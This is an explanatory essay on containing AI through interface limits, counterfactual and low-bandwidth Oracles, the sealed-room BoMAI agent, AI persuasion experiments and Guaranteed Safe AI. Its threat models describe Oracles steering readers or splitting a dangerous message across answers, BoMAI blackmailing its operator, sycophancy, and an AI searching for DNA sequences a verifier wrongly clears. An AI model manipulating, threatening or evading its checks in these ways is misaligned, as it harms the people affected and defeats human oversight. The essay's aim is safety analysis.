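The world in which nobody reads a prediction may differ from the one in which people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read a prediction, the company earned a fixed profit. If people read it, investors and customers reacted, and the company earned 70% of the fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted one. For example, a company with a fixed profit of 6 earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 when people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for the predictions nobody read, but not for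 the ones people read.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that people who ask a question know they will read the answer, so a forecast that assumes nobody reads it describes the wrong world. It proposes a forecast that remains correct after publication. For this company, that forecast is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. But people sometimes want to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks hope that acting on the warning will make it false.

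The design also restricts which questions people can usefully ask. The automatic system must be able to score the answer, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer is erased. People also must not ask another Oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first Oracle might then predict a world in which they read the second one's answer.

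The PocketFlow theorem holds for any output, whereas this argument shows only that a system which maximizes this particular reward gains nothing by steering readers. If training produced a system that had some other goal or made mistakes, the interface would deliver a harmful answer like any other. An honest answer can also influence people even when the system has no incentive to influence them, as the prediction of 6 did.

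Later proposals have the same limits. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes training that penalizes a predictor for wrong forecasts but never for the consequences of publishing them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking an AI for probabilities on the assumption that its output has no influence, then having a second instance judge whether showing the answer to people might cause harm. The second instance does address the effect on readers, but it needs a theory of readers, which nobody has.

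### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth Oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that people consider safe. A list of 1,024 options limits each answer to 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Software can enforce this limit on every output, so it belongs in a specification, like the refund gate's $100 limit.

The limit applies to each answer, so after n answers the Oracle can have sent up to 10n bits, which allows 1,024ⁿ different sequences. A hundred answers can carry 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of plain text. Some sequence of answers may be dangerous even if each item on the list is harmless. Suppose people consider any 5-bit message safe and want a 10-bit answer, so they ask two Oracles for half each. If they can reward the Oracles only after combining the halves, each Oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.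 Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require people to verify and reward each answer before asking for the next, and each Oracle must maximize only the reward for its current answer. These rules remove the incentive to plan a dangerous sequence, but they do not reduce the number of possible sequences.

People read this Oracle's answers, so it still has an incentive to influence them through its choice from the list. Suppose the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the Oracle gets a higher reward the better its chosen company's stock performs over the next week. If investors buy whatever it names, its best choice may be a small company whose share price they can easily push up, and its answer would then partly cause the result it appears to predict.

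Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the Oracle gives one. A question about next week's weather has this property. Whether a question about stocks has it depends on how investors react to the Oracle, and the Oracle's own answers can make an assumption about that reaction false.

Even when an agent can only choose from a short list of answers, the meaning of each answer depends on the question. "Yes" is harmless by itself, but it can do great damage as a reply to "Is it safe to restart the reactor?" Whoever approves the list must therefore consider which questions people will ask.

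### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke's companies are an instance of what *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls performativity, in which a prediction changes the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Standard machine learning fits a model to data from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the deployed model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using that model. A model θ* is performatively stable if

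θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of error, and E is its average over data Z. The condition means that once people use the model and react to it, no other model fits the resulting data better, so retraining on that data would return the same model.

One of their examples works for a bank with two equally common groups of applicants. The bank forecasts that a member of the risky group will default with probability 0.5 + θ, and a member of the safe group with probability 0.5 − θ. The true probability for the risky group is 0.5 + μ + εθ, where ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the outcome, and the safe group mirrors it. Let μ and ε both be 0.2:

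- If the bank treats everyone alike (θ = 0), 70% of the risky group default.
- If it learns from these data and forecasts 70%, 74% default.
- If it retrains and forecasts 74%, 74.8% default.
- Further retraining approaches 75%. At this forecast exactly 75% default, so it is the stable point, θ* = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25.

The bank can get a smaller average squared error than the stable forecast gives. Among all the models it could deploy, the error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333, where the bank forecasts an 83.3% default rate for the risky group and 76.7% default. The forecast is too high, but it makes the outcome more extreme and therefore easier to predict, so the error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. A system that maximizes accuracy on published forecasts can thus gain by pushing people toward predictable behavior, even if nobody intended it to influence them. The unread-answer design removes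 this gain.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function has a suitable shape and the data do not react too strongly to the model, and that it can fail to converge if any of these conditions does not hold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows how to reach stability in more settings, but a stable forecast can still be harmful. For example, if depositors withdraw their money when an Oracle announces that their bank will fail, and leave it there when the Oracle announces that the bank is sound, either announcement will come true. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* makes the general point that there are often several forecasts that publication would confirm, and that choosing among them is itself an act.

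Checking accuracy afterwards does not reveal the choice. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that an algorithm can always find forecasts that remain calibrated after publication, however people react, provided the outcomes lie in a bounded range. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Such forecasts can pass every statistical test of their agreement with the outcomes, so an observer might conclude that the forecaster is very good and has no influence. Perdomo also shows that they can be useless. If a forecast of 50% makes everyone hesitate and half of them then act, the forecast is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict who will act.

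In all of this work, the people who deploy the model usually don't know the function D(·), which describes how people react. The bank can at least estimate it, because a forecast is one number and a default is easy to record. For free text, the function's input could be any string, and its output could be anything a reader might believe or do.

### Sealing the reader inside the boundary

Another approach is to extend the system boundary to include the reader. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) do this physically in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their system, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door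 opens, and BoMAI receives zero reward for the remaining time.

BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize the reward of the current episode only. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot act there until the door opens. By then the rewards are final, so gaining power outside the room cannot increase them. During the episode, the room's walls provide the effect exclusivity that software engineers otherwise have to establish one channel at a time.

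The argument has a gap because BoMAI plans with a learned model of the world, which might be wrong. For instance, the reward in that model might be whatever number the computer's memory finally holds. BoMAI could then try to persuade the operator to start something outside that later alters the memory. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this model and the correct one make the same predictions, so BoMAI can't learn from experience which is correct.

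Cohen and colleagues therefore favor models that need little memory. A model that may use ℓ cells of memory during an episode starts with a weight proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.01, each extra cell divides the weight by 100. A model that tracks only the room during the episode can compute the rest of the world afterward, when memory is unlimited. A model in which rewards depend on outside events that BoMAI sets in motion has to compute those events during the episode, which should take more memory.

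They call a world-model benign if the rewards in it do not depend on outside events caused by the actions of the same episode. Writing νᵢ for the model that BoMAI considers most probable at the start of episode i, the theorem is:

lim (β → 0) P(there is an i₀ such that νᵢ is benign for every i > i₀) = 1

In words, with a severe enough penalty on memory, BoMAI will almost certainly reach a point after which it always plans with a benign model. It then sees no benefit in influencing the outside world. The proof needs these assumptions:

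- **Prior support.** The true description of the environment is among the models that BoMAI considers. To ensure this, the set has to be so large that nobody could run the algorithm.
- **Space requirements.** Every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true one.
- **An intact computer.** Nobody has tampered with the machine that runs the algorithm.

In the proof, the most probable model eventually becomes accurate, and a small β eventually excludes models that use more memory than the true one. By the space assumption, every accurate model that remains is benign. As evidence for that assumption, Cohen and colleagues report that successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, though they regard this only as a proof of concept.

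The theorem does not specify when i₀ occurs. Cohen and colleagues prove nothing about earlier episodes but offer an informal argument. They expect that long before BoMAI knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there, it will have learned that an open door ends its rewards.

The theorem concerns BoMAI's reasons for acting and does not limit what the operator does with its answers after leaving the room. Suppose the operator asked for a drug design and rewarded a convincing one. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can recognize correctness. A flawed design could therefore leave the room and harm patients, although BoMAI gains nothing from the harm. Cohen and colleagues do not consider deception dangerous, because people can discover a faulty answer and return with a better-informed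 team. That team can ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal. This works if people discover the fault before it does serious damage.

Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously, since BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This assumes that a frightened operator would do nothing, and what BoMAI writes may make that less likely.

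Today's chatbots do not operate in a sealed room. They answer millions of people, who can act on each reply at once. Developers train them partly on ratings from people who have read the answers, so they have an incentive to please the reader, and its effects are visible. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues found advice from several language models to be more sycophantic, or more inclined to flatter and agree, than human advice.

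### AI against debaters and canvassers

Theories of steering leave open how much a written answer can move a reader, but experiments have begun to measure it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. Participants were assigned partners at random and were not told whether their partner was a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes.

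The human persuaders had strong incentives. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group shifted agreement compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems shifted it.

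| Human persuaders | Shift by humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems shifted agreement by about 13 points. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The coaching let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not significantly improve their results.

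The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested why the AI did better. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants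 felt that their partner had made things up, so an assumption that readers will notice false statements would have failed in this experiment.

The results are limited because the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, the donation was small, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. A system that only answers questions might shift opinions less. But the instruction was to provide information, which a question-answering system also does.

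### How long the effects last

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who re-rated the proposals, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and the 1.9-point estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3.

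In an earlier experiment led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked with GPT-4o about a political statement. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. Both studies suggest that most of the effect of one political conversation fades, though in the later study a small part was still detectable after five to ten months.

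Other effects may last longer. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 participants and found no detectable decay in the effect after two weeks. In a healthcare experiment, *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients could use a chatbot through a link that expired after their medical visit. An effect on their diagnostic tests persisted at visits months later, although they sought care no more or less often than other patients. The effect may have continued outside the interface because the chatbot changed what patients asked their doctors for, or because they went on using other AI tools.

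### What an interface can limit

An operator can specify and enforce limits on how much an Oracle writes. A gate could hold every message to 51 words and delay it by 92 seconds, the targets that Hackenburg and colleagues set for the constrained AI. In their experiment, these limits removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters, but it was still about as persuasive as they were, at roughly 10 points. A 51-word message takes about 2,400 bits as plain text, while an answer chosen from a list of 1,024 takes 10. None of these experiments tested a limit as strict as 10 bits.

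Limiting the number of messages seems to help less. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. A full dialogue reduced belief by about 13 points more than a control conversation did, and a single tailored message reduced it by about 10 points more than the control.

Topic limits are easy to enforce if people choose their question from a menu and the answer comes from a list. With free text, a program has to classify each answer by topic, and that program becomes part of the trusted base. In the persuasion experiments, the AI led on all ten issues, so excluding a few sensitive topics would not make the remaining answers neutral.

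Software can also check who receives an answer, so an operator might allow only trained experts to read them. Like the sealed room, this reduces the number of people exposed, but it may do little to protect each of them. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about an issue beforehand, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

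All these limits concern the string, its timing or its destination. For the effect on a reader, the argument relies only on measurements, which are averages over particular models, instructions and readers. A proof would have to cover the most persuasive answer a system could write to the most susceptible person it may address, and an experiment cannot show that it has included either. These experiments also have not established what happens when people talk to the same system every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as an open question.

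Operators can still keep measuring, as airlines do with pilots. One way, which Armstrong and O'Rourke did not propose, is to use the erasures in their first design. Chance decides which answers are erased unread, so the erased cases form a control group, and comparing their outcomes with those of the other cases shows what reading the answers changed. For the company with a fixed profit of 6, the comparison would be 6 against 7.8. The method works only for recorded outcomes, and it needs enough erasures to detect a small effect, so people must give up some useful answers.

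## Guaranteed Safe AI: modeling the world beyond the interface

A proof that an agent's messages obey limits on length, timing or recipients does not cover their effect on the reader. The opposite strategy is to extend the formal model past the interface until it covers the harms people want to prevent. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) turned this strategy into a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that without a model of the world, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but people usually care about what happens afterward.

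Dalrymple and colleagues use a machine that makes DNA to order as one of their example domains. Such machines are useful in medicine, but someone could also order genetic material for a pathogen, perhaps with an AI's help. A proof at the interface could show that the machine accepts only correctly formed orders from registered customers. They want to show that the risk of harm from any sequence the machine makes stays below a stated bound, which requires the model to include some biology.

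### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. For the DNA machine, it relates the structure of molecules to disease.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Here, the machine must refuse sequences that could help to produce pathogens or toxic substances, and accept useful ones.
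- The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, provided that the world model is right. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, to overestimate the range of possibilities. In Zave and Jackson's scheme, the world model is K expressed mathematically, and the safety specification is much closer to R than the refund gate's limit was. For the DNA machine, the boundary moves from the order form to the edge of the disease model, but what customers do with the DNA they receive is still outside it.

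The model needs more or less detail depending on the specification and the context of use, meaning the setting and tasks for which people deploy the system. Operators can restrict this context, for example by deploying a system for a limited time and then switching it to a safe mode unless someone verifies it again.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

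| Component | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Causal models that experts have fully audited (3) | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world (5) |
| Safety specification (0 to 7) | A pool of human judges (1) | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties (3) | Everything that people might want, in all contexts (7) |
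| Verifier (0 to 10) | Ad hoc tests (1) | Automated search for inputs that cause failures (4) | A proof short enough for people to read and check (10) |

For strong guarantees they want a verifier at level 8 or above, which at least bounds how much of the system's behavior remains unexamined.

The top level of the world-model scale is the strategy described in the earlier sections. The refund gate, for example, needs no model of customers, but it reaches only level 3 on the specification scale because it limits only the money paid out. Confining an agent to an interface and modeling the world beyond it therefore belong to one framework, and engineers can combine them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling a system's sensors at level 5, but accept that nobody can model social phenomena that rigorously.

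Specifications get harder to write the closer they come to what people want. Engineers can replace a vague term such as "harm" with a measurable proxy, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy that tracks harm in normal situations may stop doing so once an AI optimizes for it. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous concept like harm must be incomplete. A list of forbidden pathogens avoids the ambiguity but covers only the pathogens on it.

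### Proofs about models

Critics object that proofs apply to symbols and rules, and that no complete set of rules exists for biology or society. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, made an older version of this objection in "The Limits of Correctness" (1985). He argued that a proof of correctness shows only that a program agrees with its specification, and that there is no comparable theory of how the underlying model relates to the world. He cited a 1960 incident in which an American early-warning radar in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported a Soviet missile attack. A program can meet its specification and still make this mistake if its designers did not think of the moon.

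Recent critics have added figures on the scale of the modeling problem. In 2022, a leading simulation of a very simple cell, with two billion atoms, covered 20 minutes of the cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last for weeks. Even a perfect simulation would need initial data, and Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. A chatbot's developers do not know whose mind to model, because a user may post its answer anywhere. To prove that a program never triggers a fault in another company's database server, a verifier would need that server's code, including bugs that nobody has found.

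Critics also point to the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally checked it for internal faults, but roughly half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

### Models that err on the safe side

Supporters reply that a model can be useful without being exact. For an action a, let T(a) be the set of outcomes that could really follow, and M(a) the set that the model allows. The model is conservative if

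T(a) ⊆ M(a) for every action a

which means that it never rules out something that can happen. If the verifier shows that M(a) contains no harmful outcome, then T(a) contains none either. A model that says only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can support such a proof without predicting the temperature.

For DNA, this approach would not require simulating a whole body. To show that a virus cannot infect people, supporters propose checking each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells, to confirm that no pair lets the virus into a cell. This requires modeling only a tiny patch of cell membrane. Supporters accept that the check would also refuse some useful sequences, including certain gene therapies.

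This removes the need for a complete simulation, but Smith's objection still applies, because someone has to establish that T(a) ⊆ M(a), and the moon was in T but not in M. Making M(a) larger reduces the risk of leaving out a real outcome, but if M(a) is too large, it contains harmful outcomes for every action, and the verifier can approve nothing.

The problem is clearest when modeling people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person in the model a set of possible behaviors and requiring the specification to hold for all of them, as the proofs about ACAS X did for compliant pilots. Many real pilots fell outside that small set. For customers who read free text, a conservative set includes believing almost anything and sending money to a stranger, so the verifier would reject nearly every reply. The engineer can shrink the set only by assuming how people react, which nobody could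 check in the case of the Oracles.

The framework's supporters largely concede this. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and interpretable, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. Other supporters say that the approach does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on individual choices that do not average out. They expect it to work better for electrical grids and supply chains. Critics complain that supporters cite powerful AI in open settings to show that the framework is important, but cite closed settings to show that it is feasible. This is a reasonable objection to claims that the framework covers AI risk in general, but not to a proof about a power grid.

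### Designing the world to fit the proof

Another reply is that, although no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, engineers can choose to build programs and hardware in a form that makes proof easy. They can then place a gatekeeper between an AI and its effects. Like Lean's kernel, the gatekeeper checks proofs, and it accepts a solution only with a valid proof that it meets the specification. If the AI must also prove that its solution is the only correct one, it can only give that solution or decline, so it has at most one bit with which to influence anything else.

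One supporter applies this to DNA synthesis by having a biosafety board list the permitted sequences, so that engineers need to prove only that the machine makes nothing else. This is a strong reply, but it returns to a narrow interface instead of modeling disease. Dalrymple and colleagues list building machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens as one of the near-term tasks that need no complex world model.

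They also argue that a dangerous AI would have to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate models must be too. This inference is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, whereas a verifier has to bound the results of every action the system might take. The AI's predictions may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

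More modestly, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over a system whose assumptions are implicit in its training data, because experts can dispute a written assumption, although writing it down does not make it easier to test.

### Detecting a wrong model at run time

Some wrong assumptions can be detected while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car. Its world model is a set of scenarios describing the road, the weather, other vehicles and people, and the car's full specification applies only in these scenarios. Monitors check during the drive whether the assumptions still hold. If they don't, a simpler backup system takes over, with a smaller specification and weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Switching the car off would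 not be safe, so the backup has to bring it to a safe state.

Suppose the car has been proved safe only on dry roads, and heavy rain begins. The main proof no longer applies, but the passengers remain safe if the monitor detects the rain, the backup takes over soon enough, and the backup's assumptions hold in rain. Supporters propose checking at each step that the backup could still recover from any state the main controller might reach next. The verifier then needs to check only a few steps ahead.

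A short horizon helps for another reason. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate, a proof over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a thousand, this is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. But ε is an assumption about the world. If engineers estimated it from ordinary operation, it may be far too low for an agent whose plans lead to situations the data did not include.

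The system can also change its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a self-driving car's safe record over a million miles may no longer indicate future safety if human drivers grow used to such cars and drive more aggressively near them. A monitor could detect this change, since the car's sensors measure other cars' speeds and distances.

A monitor needs a written specification of what to check. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) points out that models trained to predict often leave operating assumptions, limits on uncertainty and safety constraints outside the model. For example, such a model may have learned that poor visibility goes with more collisions without representing how much a drop in visibility would reduce the car's safety.

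The monitor also needs a signal before the harm occurs. A car's sensors can provide one, but a DNA machine has no sensor for illness in someone who receives its product weeks later.

Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor tests whether it is. One critic therefore overstates the case in remarking that monitoring would be pointless for anyone who really believed in the guarantee. But where no monitor can work in time, the guarantee is only as reliable as the model.

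### One DNA machine with two boundaries

We can compare the two strategies directly using the DNA machine. Suppose an AI proposes sequences and the requirement is that nobody falls ill from them. In the first design, the machine makes only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. In the second, it makes any sequence that passes a check against a conservative model of cell entry.

| | Approved list | Model of cell entry |
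|---|---|---|
| What the proof establishes | The machine makes only sequences on the list | The machine makes only sequences whose proteins cannot enter human cells, according to the model |
| What must be true about biology | The board judged each listed sequence correctly | The model misses no route to harm, for any sequence |
| Whether anyone can check it | Yes, one sequence at a time | Experiments can refute it but cannot cover every sequence |
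| How the AI could undermine it | By misleading the board | By finding a sequence that the model wrongly clears |

Both designs also assume that no order bypasses the check, that the machine makes what the order specifies, and that customers do not turn harmless products into harmful ones. The wider model replaces the board's many separate judgments with one general claim about biology, so researchers can order new sequences without waiting for a review.

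The general claim is harder to check because it covers sequences that nobody has studied. It is also incomplete, because the specification covers toxic substances as well as pathogens, and a toxin need not enter cells the way a virus does. Engineers would have to add a model for each further kind of harm.

The AI makes the difference larger. If the model wrongly clears one dangerous sequence in a million, ordinary customers will rarely order it by accident, but an AI that understands biology better than the model's authors could search for it. The list can only be wrong about the sequences already on it, although a persuasive AI might influence what the board adds.

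Engineers could instead require approval from both the board and the wider model. An error in the model could then block a harmless order but could not release a sequence that the board had refused. The model could also catch some of the board's mistakes, but new sequences would again have to wait for the board.

In other systems, a wider model reduces what people must assume, as when seL4's developers removed the compiler from their list of assumptions. The shop could similarly model the payment service's retry code and prove, rather than assume, that the service pays each request once. Programmers wrote the compiler and the retry code to behave in an exactly defined way, but nobody designed human cells for verification.

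### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put the framework into practice through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program that Dalrymple launched. ARIA (2025) said the program aimed to combine "scientific world-models and mathematical proofs". In *Safeguarded AI*, the updated thesis she published as program director in May 2026, Ammann recalls that the program originally aimed to show that frontier AI can bring economic benefits in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and thereby to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through verifiable gatekeepers. ARIA initially considered domains including energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

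The program then changed direction in steps. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains why the agency stopped an £18 million track to develop specialized machine-learning systems. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the needed capabilities would soon arrive anyway. The agency moved the money to an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to build formal models and proofs.

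ARIA then dropped its planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity. According to the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because AI progress had refuted the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the program now focuses on making society more resilient.

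ARIA has reported little so far from domains that need a wide model. Its showcase project, SAILS, concerns the supply of medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test systems, but ARIA does not report a deployed controller with a safety guarantee. ARIA has also funded 22 theory projects to develop a language for models that conservatively cover many kinds of systems.

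Most current work is on software. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, to test whether AI can make such proofs practical at scale. Since September 4, 2026, ARIA has also accepted proposals continuously for security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack what they build. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* reports that £20 million is available.

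The program has thus moved toward systems with narrow, exactly defined interfaces. ARIA's stated reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, so the move does not show that wide models failed. Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices later, though the program ends in late 2027. For models of climate, epidemics or economies, she expects verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness, which is close to Smith's 1985 account of what proofs establish. She writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, what people must trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The program is therefore funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.
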